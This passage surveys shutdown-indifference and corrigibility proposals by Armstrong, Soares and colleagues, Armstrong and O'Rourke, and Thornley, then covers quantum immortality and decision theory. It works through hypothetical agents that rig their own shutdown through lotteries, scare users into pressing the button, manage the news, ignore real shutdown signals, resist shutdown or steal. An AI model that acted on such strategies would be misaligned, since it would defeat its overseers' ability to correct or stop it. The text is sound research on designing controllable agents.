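Another commenter noticed that an agent with Armstrong's correction behaves as though it were certain that X will be 0, and Armstrong agreed. The commenter had suggested getting the same behaviour by changing the agent's beliefs instead, setting the probability of every X = 1 world to zero and scaling up the other probabilities. Armstrong preferred to change the utilities, because an AI with altered beliefs might work out that someone had tampered with them, and if X turned out to be 1, it would have seen something it thought impossible.

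*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that reprints online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a danger in this kind of agent. An AI that acts as if nobody could press its button has a reason to terrify its user into pressing it after every setback. If setbacks always lead to a press, then on the AI's assumption that a press is impossible, setbacks are impossible too. The lottery plan works the same way, with a helper in place of the frightened user.

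Whether it works depends again on the grouping. Say a project has an even chance of ending at 100 or, after a setback, at 40. An AI that rules out a press from the start, and frightens its user into pressing after every setback, values the project at 100. If the credit for a press depends on the history up to that press, the setback is already part of it. A press is then worth 40 and the project 70, with or without the scare. (This assumes that the user sometimes fails to press, so that the credit exists.)

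Grouping by history does not stop the agent from betting on X itself. Armstrong pointed out in the thread that a reward promised for X = 0 adds to the agent's utility even if X = 1, while a reward promised for X = 1 adds nothing. Suppose the explosives fail once in a million times, and someone sells the agent a ticket that costs 1 and pays 2 if they fail. With its original utility function, the agent would value the ticket at −0.999998, even ignoring the damage from an explosion. With the correction, it counts a gain of 1 whether or not the explosives fail. It therefore buys the ticket, and will trigger the explosives itself if that is the only way to get the measurement made.

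The odds make no difference to this bet, just as they made no difference to quila's agent with a perfect pause. In Armstrong's view, such promises do not break the indifference, because the agent still does not care how X comes out. Armstrong thought that only a technology that could alter quantum probabilities, or an offer to reward the agent for ceasing to be indifferent, could break it. An agent with this correction would turn down a bad ticket in any ordinary lottery, but its designers would have to make sure nobody, including the agent, could set up a bet on the detonator.

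## Later designs tested against the lottery

Armstrong's 2010 correction avoids the lottery problem by making the agent indifferent only to whether an attempt to shut it down succeeds, not to whether anyone makes one. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a drawback of this approach for an agent whose makers may want to replace its utility function. The agent is indifferent between a world in which its makers replace the function and a world in which they try and fail. But the world after a failed attempt is an odd one, in which people panic and try again by other means.

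Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody tries to shut it down. If someone tries and the device fails, people soon cut the power, and the work is worth only 3. The correction therefore gives the agent 3 if the shutdown succeeds. An attempt lowers the agent's payoff by 7 whether or not it works, so if the chance of an attempt is 0.5, the agent would give up as much as 3.5 to persuade its operators not to try.

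Removing that motive means making the agent indifferent to what people decide. But the agent's actions affect those decisions, so it may be able to make them depend on a lottery draw. Each later design has to widen the event without making the lottery plan possible again.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues examined a version of indifference for a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, then observes whether anyone has pressed the button, then acts again. Its utility is U_N, the normal function, if there is no press. After a press it is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and

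f(a) = E[U_N given no press, after a] − E[U_S given a press, after a].

As in Armstrong's correction, a bonus (the first term) makes up for what the agent could have expected without a press, and a penalty (the second) cancels what it can expect from shutting down. An action is therefore worth

E[U given a] = E[U_N given no press, after a].

This is the same conditional expected utility that quila's definition produced, and it has the same weakness. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent is about to watch a coin toss worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. If a clean shutdown scores 1 under U_S, the arm raises f from 4 to 9, and an agent that gets tails and shuts down receives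 1 + 9 = 10.

Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The agent acts as though committing to press the button after bad news would prevent the bad news. They add that the outcome it aims for can be arbitrarily unlikely. This design therefore fails against the lottery plan, as quila's did.

Like quila's agent, it also gains by preventing presses that follow good news. If its programmers tended to press whenever something it valued highly happened, it would have a reason to change them.

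In the coin example, the agent observes the toss and the press together, in a single observation. Soares and colleagues note that for an agent that acts and observes many times, f needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history. An agent that saw tails before the press would then gain nothing from the arm, just as quila's lottery agent failed under the late prior when it watched the draw.

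The penalty term causes trouble even without a gamble. An agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Runaway machines would lower U_S, but the penalty would shrink by the same amount, so the agent would lose nothing.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem. The agent would work out what would have happened under some fixed supposition, instead of averaging over the worlds in which no press occurs.

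### Events the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, built two methods of this kind. They first define an event as unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and as riggable otherwise. The agent may still learn about an unriggable event. For example, a weather forecast changes the probability the agent assigns to rain, even though the agent can't change the weather.

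The condition must hold "after any history", so equal overall probabilities are not enough. Suppose a fair coin decides a lottery, and the agent can choose to pause after heads, to pause after tails, or to let a separate fair coin decide whether it pauses. Each policy gives a pause an overall probability of 0.5. But once the lottery coin has landed tails, the probabilities are 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the pause is riggable.

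If shutdown were unriggable, the agent would not need a carefully calculated credit. Give every shutdown the same fixed score c, and a policy is worth

P(shutdown) × c + P(no shutdown) × E[u given no shutdown].

The agent's policy affects only the last factor, so the agent acts as though shutdown were impossible and cannot arrange for shutdown to happen in the worlds where it loses. However, a button that people press in response to the agent's behaviour is riggable.

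Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difficulty with a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and judging by looks is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 for asking to see identification. Humans spot-check 1% of customers, and the robot loses 1 if they find it made a mistake. It gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving one without. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough is worth about 0.50 per customer, while giving them to everybody is worth 0.99, so the robot gives them to everybody.

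Their *policy counterfactual* replaces the event the robot could rig with what would have happened under a default policy. In the example, the default is to check everyone's identification, and the robot's reward depends on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband under that default. All adults and no one else would have had one, and the robot can't change anyone's age, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The robot doesn't have to follow the default itself, which would score −1 per customer under the original rewards.

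This stops the lottery plan. Suppose the default is to buy no ticket and leave the button alone. If the agent buys a ticket and builds an arm that presses the button after a loss, it changes whether the button is pressed, but not whether people would have pressed it under the default. If they would not have pressed it, an agent that loses and shuts down keeps its ordinary score. In the raffle, the plan is again worth 5, compared with 14 for carrying on.

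The same feature makes the button useless for controlling the agent. If the operators would never shut down an idle agent, the agent keeps its normal reward even when they press the button because of something it is actually doing. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method does not suit designers who want control in the actual world.

Their *causal counterfactual* is meant to give people that control. It uses two unriggable events, one that can happen only if there is a press and one that can happen only if there is not. More exactly, the probability of the first event can never exceed the lowest probability of a press that the agent could bring about, and the probability of the second can never exceed the lowest probability of no press that it could bring about. The agent gets the shutdown reward if the first event happens, the normal reward if the second happens, and nothing if neither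 does. The design also requires that the agent can never be certain that neither event has happened, and that each event is independent of the reward attached to it.

At the concert, the two events are a person checking a customer who is of age and a person checking one who is too young. The robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on the 1% of customers who are checked. But the robot usually cannot tell which ones, so it treats every customer as though a person were checking.

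A shutdown button could work in a similar way, though this version is only an illustration. A hidden randomiser presses the button in 1% of worlds, disables it in another 1%, and otherwise leaves it to people. If the agent observes a press, it knows that the button was working, so only the shutdown reward can count, and it shuts down. The normal reward counts only in worlds where the button is disabled, and there the arm that responds to a lost ticket cannot press it. In those worlds the agent wins and loses at the true odds, so the raffle is worth 14 with or without the arm. The lottery plan therefore fails, and people keep control of the agent.

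However, the agent's surroundings must satisfy independence, and someone could break it by offering the agent a bet on the randomiser. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 2 if the button is disabled. The agent counts the profit in the 1% of worlds where it wins and ignores the price in the 98% that carry no reward. Armstrong's 2010 agent was vulnerable to bets on its detonator in the same way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also revised the idea of a compensating reward. In their version, the agent's reward changes at a fixed time, and the agent then receives extra reward equal to the difference between the best it could have expected under the old reward and what it expects under the new one. Both amounts depend on the history it has observed, so an agent that had already lost the raffle would be credited with 9. Because the change happens in every world, the agent can't use it to separate winners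 from losers. But the arrangement is fragile, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this part of its reward.

### Stratified indifference

Armstrong used a lottery to test other forms of compensation. In his example, people will give an agent one of two utility functions, u or v. The two are currently equally likely, but the agent could force the choice. The agent also holds a ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise the value of whichever function people have chosen to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5.

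If the agent does nothing, it expects 0.1 when people choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v, which averages 0.325. (Armstrong printed 0.525 for v's contribution to this average, but a commenter noticed that it should be 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275.) Without compensation, the agent would force people to choose v, which would raise its expectation to 0.55.

Under the simplest compensation rule, when people choose v, the agent receives the average score of the worlds where they choose u. Doing nothing is then worth 0.1. But the agent can arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Every world where they choose u then scores 1, and the agent receives the same score in all the others, so the plan is worth 1. Another rule weights the two choices by their original even odds, even if the agent has since changed those odds. Under this rule, doing nothing is worth 0.325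 and the lottery plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Armstrong calls this plan the lottery manipulation, and it scores higher than doing nothing under both rules.

Stratified indifference scores each world by the function that people *would* have chosen there if the agent had done nothing:

score of a = P(u by default) × E[u after a, in worlds that were u by default] + P(v by default) × E[v after a, in worlds that were v by default].

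The example has four kinds of world.

| Ticket | Choice by default | Probability | Score if the agent does nothing | Score under the lottery plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loses | u | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| loses | v | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wins | u | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| wins | v | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.325** | **0.3** |

Only the fourth kind changes. There, the plan makes people choose u, so the agent spends its winnings on u although its score still depends on v. The plan now does worse than doing nothing. (An earlier version of the idea sorted worlds by the values that u and v would take. Its printed formula has a minus sign where its own calculation adds, and the calculation also comes to 0.3.)

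An action can still score 0.75 in another way. Suppose it sets u to 1 and v to 0.5 in every world and separately lowers the chance that people choose u to 0.1. The odds of each choice, and the value of each function when people choose it, are the same as under the lottery plan. But u is now 1 even where people choose v, and by default they would have chosen u half the time, so the action scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Armstrong regards this as correct, because raising u is a real improvement and the agent is supposed to ignore the change in odds. Scored by the functions people actually choose, however, the action is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.425 for an improvement worth 0.225 by that standard.

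The agent's attention to a choice that people never made also affects shutdown. Armstrong writes that the agent has no particular desire to preserve the mechanism by which people choose, although it does want to find out what they would have chosen. It is not reflectively stable, meaning it may have reason to alter its own design. A commenter, jessicata, imagined that some people are patient and would leave an idle agent running, while others would shut it down. The agent tries to find out which kind it is dealing with and shuts down only if it concludes they are impatient. If it concludes they are patient, it ignores an actual shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed with this description. Stratification also defeats the lottery plan, with much the same drawbacks as the policy counterfactual.

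### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up compensation altogether. Thornley's earlier theorem, under which an agent could be neutral about shutdown only through exact equality, assumes that preferences are complete, but they need not be. Someone with incomplete preferences might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips.

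Thornley proposes designing agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so this means the agent would choose between them at random. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to do this by lowering their reward when they repeatedly choose the same length.

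The options open to a capable agent are seldom single lives. Each gives some probability to every length. For these choices, Thornley shows that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Write X_i for what option X offers given that shutdown comes at time i, and u_i(X_i) for its expected utility. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser compares options by

Σ P(i given X) × u_i(X_i),

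while an agent that follows Neutrality+ compares them by

Σ u_i(X_i).

The agent ignores the probability of each length. Its designers can weight some lengths more than others by scaling the utility functions, but the agent's actions do not affect these weights. It therefore acts as though it cannot change its chance of being shut down at any given time. Armstrong's 2010 agent, by contrast, acts as though shutdown will not happen, and would make long-term investments even when it was almost sure to be shut down before they paid off.

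The agent usually lets people shut it down, because spending resources to delay shutdown lowers its utility at each length and brings no benefit that it counts. But the expected utilities in the formula are conditional on length, so the agent could still choose the lottery plan. Suppose that in the raffle, shutdown comes either early, before the agent does its other work, or late. The table compares three options and weights each length equally.

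| Option | Average if shutdown is early | Average if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ticket, with shutdown unrelated to the draw | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Ticket, with early shutdown exactly when it loses | −1 | 59 | 58 |

Tying shutdown to the draw raises the policy's value. The early column falls from 4 to −1 because this agent, unlike quila's, doesn't credit a loser with the winner's score. But all the losses are now in that column, and its weight stays the same however common they are. The agent in effect replaces the lottery's odds with the fixed weights of the two lengths, so with equal weights it treats any ticket as an even bet. If a ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 500,000, buying it scores −1 + 499,999 = 499,998, against 0 for staying at home with no other work. Designers who want a useful agent will probably give early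 shutdown a small weight, which makes the plan even more attractive to the agent.

The agent can't get this result just by going idle. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so an agent that has broken down still counts as running. If the agent merely stops working after losing the raffle, its late average is 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × (−1) = 5. To benefit from a loss, it needs a helper that sends the signal or gets the operators to send it.

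Thornley acknowledges that Neutrality+ lets an agent manage the news, and illustrates this with a coin toss. The agent earns 2 before the time when an early shutdown might come. If the coin lands one way, the agent will keep running but earn nothing more. If it lands the other way, the agent will probably be shut down early, but will earn another 3 if it isn't. Its average earnings given a late shutdown are 2.5. Building a robot beforehand to resist shutdown in the second case raises that average to 3.33 and leaves the average given an early shutdown at 2, so the agent builds it.

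Thornley doubts that this would cause much trouble in practice, partly because the agent has to bind itself before it learns whether its ticket has won. Once it knows that the ticket has lost, paying to bring on shutdown would only make it worse off at each length. Commitments also cost something. If the robot costs 1, the sum of the two averages falls from 4.5 to about 3.33, and the agent does not build it.

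The cost of a helper gives much less protection against the lottery, because the prize can be arbitrarily large. With a prize of 500,000 and equal weights, the agent would pay almost 250,000 for a reliable helper.

Thornley also expects the agent to use the cheapest method available, and people would probably notice that method. In one example, a conspicuous robot is half a unit cheaper than a hidden one but raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. The agent ignores that chance, so it chooses the conspicuous robot. Its operators could therefore stop a lottery plan before the draw, although the agent would still prefer the plan.

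If committing in secret took the fewest resources, Thornley thinks the agent would probably commit to shutting itself down at once unless it received the very best news. That is more or less the lottery plan, and Thornley considers it fairly benign because the agent nearly always ends up switched off. This is a fair answer if the aim is to be able to shut the agent down, but whoever paid for the ticket would still probably lose their money.

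A later shutdown can be good news for the agent even when it makes no commitment. In Thornley's example, the agent thinks that surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would show that it is powerful. Allowing shutdown is worth 1 if it comes early and 3 if it comes late. Resisting is worth 0 if shutdown comes early and 10 if late, because an agent that resists and survives expects to achieve more. Neutrality+ with equal weights therefore favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make hardly any effort. Its chance of a late shutdown would then rise only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

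Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. The agent steals because theft leaves it $1 better off whether or not it is shut down early, even though honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. They could also retrain it to avoid lottery tickets, but they would have to do the same for every other kind of gamble it might find.

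Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have a high "safety tax", meaning a loss in system performance, and that whether this loss is justified depends on how much agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

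## Counting only the branches in which one survives

An agent with quila's utility function values its plans by the unpaused worlds alone because its designers wrote that rule into the function. An argument from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics leads to the same kind of average without a designer. In this interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, and the observer has a successor in each branch. Physicists use a formula called the Born rule to calculate each branch's weight, which matches the probability of that result in ordinary quantum mechanics.

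Suppose the observer no longer exists in some of the branches. Nobody can experience being dead, so any experience she has next must be in a branch where she is alive. According to this argument, she should therefore expect to survive, and should evaluate the choice only by the branches in which she does.

This is a puzzle about expectation and value, not a guide to action. Nobody has shown that the many-worlds interpretation is true, and several of its best-known defenders reject the inference that one should count only the branches in which one survives. Even if the interpretation is true, a person who takes a deadly risk dies in a share of the branches, by weight, equal to the ordinary probability of death, and the people who love her lose her in all of those branches.

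### Fifty or twenty-five

Suppose a choice has four equally likely outcomes. One pays 0, one pays 100, and in the other two the observer ceases to exist. Averaging over the outcomes she survives gives (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. Averaging over all four, with non-existence valued at 0, gives (0 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25. If she could take a sure 40 instead, she would decline it using the first method and accept it using the second.

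The 50 is a conditional expected utility, like the 59 in the raffle. It doesn't depend on the chance of survival, just as the 59 didn't depend on the chance of a pause. If the outcome worth 0 also killed the observer, the survivors' average would rise to 100, although nobody would be better off. The average over all four outcomes would stay at 25.

The figure of 25 depends on valuing non-existence at 0, which makes it no worse than surviving with nothing. Suppose instead that being alive is worth 1,000 before any prize. The sure option is then worth 1,040. Averaged over all outcomes, the gamble is worth (1,000 + 1,100) / 4 = 525, so it goes from slightly worse than the sure option to far worse. Averaged over only the outcomes in which she survives, it is worth 1,050, still 10 more than the sure option. That lead would be the same however much she valued her life, because every outcome in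 the survivors' average includes that value.

The average needs no defence for the paused AI, because that is how the AI scores its plans. A person's utility function has no such rule, so anyone who wants her to use the 50 has to argue that it reflects what she should expect, or that she should care only about the surviving branches.

### Expecting to survive

The physicist Max Tegmark takes the first approach. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien 2025) describes his position as the view that one should always expect to find oneself alive, because one can only be in a branch where one is alive.

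The philosopher David Lewis argued for a similar conclusion in a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" The title refers to a thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to describe a cat as both alive and dead. According to *david lewis science fiction part 2*, a page from a University of Manchester project, Lewis reasoned that the cat cannot expect to experience being dead, because there is no such experience. It should therefore leave out the branches where it dies and calculate its expectations from the rest. This step depends on Lewis's view that branch weights govern what one should expect to experience, so they do not apply to a branch without experiences.

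Lewis thought this result was a reason to wish the interpretation false, but not to believe it false. A branch in which someone survives can still be a bad one, and he concluded that we should expect to live forever in a more and more damaged state. Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, calls this a terrifying corollary, but questions it. Whether or not the corollary holds, counting only the branches in which one survives doesn't guarantee a good average. If the two surviving outcomes were worth −80 and −20, the average would be −50.

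### Weighing every branch

The philosopher David Papineau gives the fullest reply in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003). He was answering a different Lewis, Peter J. Lewis, who had argued that a close relative of the many-worlds interpretation has this absurd consequence. Papineau pointed out that the consequence depends on the premise that one should weigh only the good and bad results a choice brings to one's successors. One could instead weigh all the results, whether or not one has a successor to experience them. A believer in many worlds who does this makes exactly the same choices as someone who believes in a single random world.

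Papineau found three possible reasons for preferring the first premise and rejected them all. One is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any should be left out of the calculation. But a person can sensibly care whether her garden flourishes after her death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if her future experiences make one outcome good, an outcome that lacks them is worse, and that comparison is enough to include it in an expected-utility calculation. Papineau added that if this reason worked, people in a single world should also ignore the risk of death.

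David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, makes much the same objection. O'Brien thinks it misses the point, because in a single world nobody carries on after the person dies, whereas with many worlds some successor's experience always continues. That difference is real, but it does not explain why the other branches should stop mattering.

The next reason concerns probability. In the four-outcome example, the observer has a 50% chance of surviving. Afterward, any survivor can be certain of having survived. Peter Lewis had rescaled the probabilities of the outcomes in which the observer survives so that they add up to 1, and used them to make the decision. Papineau called this premature, because the observer decides while the chance of death is still 50%. O'Brien replies that on the many-worlds interpretation there are no objective chances, since every outcome happens. There are only branch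 weights, and the dispute is about how a person should turn those weights into expectations.

The last reason is that a branch might exist only if some mind experiences it. Then, at least if nobody else were there, every branch would contain the observer, so there would be none to leave out and the two premises would agree. Papineau accepted that this would rescue the argument, but most versions of the interpretation do not make branches depend on minds, and Peter Lewis had not assumed that they do.

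The physicist Sean Carroll gives less technical objections in the 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*. The first is that many people find the prospect of suddenly ceasing to exist upsetting in itself, apart from the grief it would cause others, and the branches where it happens are as real as the rest. Carroll also argues that a person's successors are different people once they have branched, so one's gains don't make up for another's losses. Someone who has just lost a dollar has little reason to be glad that a successor in another branch won a million. Taken strictly, this second argument would count against every bet that somebody loses, including bets that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser should take. The first argument doesn't have that problem, and it is enough to justify including the fatal branches in the expected-utility calculation.

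The blog post *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) imagines two strangers who each stake the same sum on a quantum event. The winner takes the pot in both versions of the bet, but the loser ceases to exist in the first and lives on, poorer, in the second. The post argues that whether someone prefers the first version should depend almost entirely on whether she would rather be dead than have lost the money. It likens the mistake of counting only the surviving branches to confusing average with total utilitarianism, since removing people who are worse off than average raises the average without helping anyone.

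### Where the dispute stands

O'Brien does not claim to refute Papineau, Wallace or Carroll. O'Brien thinks that rejecting the survivors-only view is tenable but has drawbacks for people who like many-worlds for making so few assumptions.

O'Brien first limits the view to the part of utility that comes from one's own experience, so the bereavement of family and friends still counts in full. O'Brien then separates two meanings of "What should I expect?" One is what will happen, which the Born rule answers, including branches in which the person dies. The other is which future she should expect to find herself in, and only branches where she has a successor are relevant to that. O'Brien compares this second question to asking what sort of home one could give a child if one had one, where branches without a child are irrelevant.

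The comparison shows that the second question makes sense, but not that anyone should base a choice on the answer. In the raffle, "How well does the agent do if it doesn't pause?" also has a clear answer, 59, but an agent with ordinary values that chose its policy based on that answer would average 5 instead of 14.

For ordinary choices, Wallace has a much more powerful argument, which builds on work by the physicist David Deutsch. It derives from axioms of rational choice that an agent should weight its successors by the Born rule. But Wallace doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against the survivors-only view, and O'Brien explains why the derivation can't supply one. The derivation starts with a given set of possible rewards and turns it into rational preferences. The disagreement is about whether that set should include an outcome with no experiences when the agent is considering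 only its own experience.

O'Brien argues that to show that ignoring the branches in which one dies is irrational, an opponent must accept at least one of two things. The first is a theory of personal identity that also comes from David Lewis. It holds that two people who were exactly alike all along go separate ways, rather than one person splitting into two, and that before the measurement neither knows which one she is. A 50% chance of death is then the chance of being the one who dies. But the theory requires a fact about who one is that no observation could reveal, and Carroll and Papineau both speak favourably of accounts that do without such facts. The second is a basic principle that a rational agent must value every branch. O'Brien finds this an awkward addition to a theory that people admire for its economy.

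Without either, there is no fact of the matter, and O'Brien turns to psychology. O'Brien imagines a society whose best physics implies that, at every moment for more than twenty years, it has been almost certain to perish within minutes. In the branches where it survives, its members are frightened at first, but most eventually stop worrying and come to expect survival. O'Brien takes this as a sign that the survivors-only view is the one people could accept.

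The survivors' calm is weak evidence, though, because only survivors can be consulted, and asking only them assumes the restriction that the argument was supposed to justify. O'Brien acknowledges that the vast majority of their fellow successors are dead and have no preferences, and that, from the outside, agents who hold this view are more inclined to sacrifice themselves for trivial expected gains. O'Brien answers that judging them from the outside assumes they value survival across all the branches. That may be right, but someone who does value survival across all the branches makes no mistake in using the full average, and nothing in O'Brien's argument requires her to change.

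### Copying the winner

The survivors' average makes winning look likely by leaving out the losers. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers multiplying the winners instead. A conscious computer program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with odds of a billion to one and suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket loses, the program wakes up as usual. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds so that they all see the win, and merges them back into one.

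If every copy counts equally, the winning branch has a weight of one billionth times a trillion, or 1,000, compared with about 1 for the losing branch. The program should then be about 99.9% sure of seeing a win when it wakes. Making N copies of the winner gives the same average as a pause that fails once in N losses, so a trillion copies are equivalent to an extremely reliable pause.

Yudkowsky thought that every way of responding was unattractive, and listed five "horns" despite the title:

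- *Accept the result.* A little computing power would then let people steer their own future experience into chosen branches, without anyone else being able to tell.
- *Expect to win, then to have lost.* Bostrom suggested that the program should anticipate a win after five seconds and a loss after fifteen, once the copies have merged. But a program that has seen a win will still have won ten seconds later. By the ordinary rules, its chance of a win at fifteen seconds is 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999, and Bostrom's answer puts it back near one in a billion.
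- *Deny that anyone has a personal future.* There will be various people in five seconds, and none of them is a continuation of oneself in any sense that matters. Yudkowsky could not believe that a selfish person might therefore step off a cliff without fear.
- *Deny that extra copies add weight.* This causes trouble in a universe so large that chance produces a copy of every mind somewhere, since those freak copies could no longer be outnumbered. It may not even stop the trick, because the copies could each see some slightly different detail and forget it before merging.
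- *Copy the rule from quantum mechanics.* When a quantum branch splits into a trillion and they merge again, the total weight never changes, so the trick fails. Yudkowsky could not see what would enforce a similar rule for programs on ordinary processors.

One reply, *Eliezer's Anthropic Trilemma*, considers keeping the ordinary rules by supposing that a person's future follows a single path. At a chance event, the path takes one branch according to the objective odds, and at a copying event it goes to one of the copies, each equally likely. The program's chance of winning is then still one in a billion. Most of the copies who see the win are not on the program's path, although none of them could tell whether they were.

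Other readers thought that one could choose which successors to care about. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky answered that he could resolve to care only about the versions of himself who win, but he would still wake up the next day and see the losing numbers. The same reply applies to the survivors-only argument, because deciding to value only certain branches may change which choice scores highest but gives no reason to expect a win. The paused AI avoids this mistake, since it expects to lose.

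It may be possible to settle the choice without deciding what to anticipate. One commenter tried to make probabilities of future experience work for agents that can copy and merge, but gave up and decided that such agents should not use those probabilities in their decisions. Armstrong took a similar approach in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, asking which trades the agent would accept. It would not give up one chocolate bar now for two that go to a single copy after a win, because it would lose one bar for an expected return of two divided by a million trillion. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Armstrong developed this into a general method for finding the correct decision directly, which depends on whether the copies are selfish or care about one another. Copying has some value to the program if it cares about each copy's ten seconds of delight, but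 does not change the ticket's value if the program cares only about spending the prize afterward.

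## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend

quila told k64 that functional decision theory (FDT) would make the pause lottery easier to understand. FDT is a recent rival to two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). All three tell an agent to maximise expected utility. They disagree about the words "given A" in the formula from the first section, that is, about what else an agent should suppose when it supposes that it does A.

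### Three ways of supposing an act

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the theories into a common notation. Let V be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a an act. The agent should pick the act with the highest value of:

- EDT: E[V given OBS = x and ACT = a]
- CDT: E[V given OBS = x and do(ACT = a)]
- FDT: E[V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

An EDT agent asks how good the world would probably be if it learned that it had done act a, counting every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. A CDT agent uses Judea Pearl's *do* operator, which sets the act to a, changes whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. An FDT agent applies the operator to the output of its decision procedure on input x, so anything that depends on that output also changes, including other people's predictions of the agent. P stands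 for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what.

The theories give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. An EDT agent calculates an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent takes both, because it reasons that it can't change what is already in the opaque box and that taking both brings $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the box is full. An FDT agent calculates the same payoffs as the EDT agent and makes the same choice, because it reasons that if its decision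 procedure had a different output, the predictor would have expected something different.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. If both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other.

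An FDT agent ignores coincidences of this sort. In another standard case, a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and a high risk of cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The lesion doesn't predict anybody's decision, so an FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does. An EDT agent of the simplest kind abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. (Yudkowsky and Soares think this case is so confused that philosophers should abandon it.)

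The theories also differ in how agents use observations. EDT and CDT agents condition on what they have seen, which rules out every world in which they would have seen something else. An FDT agent uses the observation to work out which output it is choosing, and keeps its original probabilities. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes, but an FDT agent takes only the box with the million, because if its procedure took both on seeing a full box, the box would probably have been empty.

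### The pause lottery under each theory

quila brought up FDT because the agent's beliefs about its own pauses have to match its policy. quila saw this as subjunctive dependence inside a single agent, which is unusual because the choice and the prediction of it are in the same place. If the agent tried to hold its beliefs fixed while it chose, it would have to revise them after choosing, then perhaps choose again, and so on without end.

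This leaves open whether only an agent that follows FDT would end up gambling. The thread doesn't work through the other theories, so the calculations below are new. They assume that a ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 500,000, and that the agent's other work is worth 10 if it doesn't pause.

With ordinary utility, staying at home is worth 10, buying the ticket and carrying on is worth 9.5, and buying it and pausing after a loss is worth about −0.5. Nobody is predicting the agent, and its choice doesn't affect the draw. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories agree whenever an act causes everything that correlates with it, so all three recommend staying at home. If an agent had bought the ticket anyway and lost, it would carry on under all three theories, because it would end the day with 9 instead of the −1 it would get by pausing.

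In another version, the paused agent receives the average score of the unpaused worlds, calculated from the beliefs it holds just before the draw. The agent chooses its plan first, and that choice causes those beliefs, so even a CDT agent can see that planning to pause after a loss raises the score it receives when paused. All three agents value the plan at 500,009, the score of an unpaused winner. After a loss, pausing brings 500,009 and carrying on brings 9, so all three pause even without a binding commitment.

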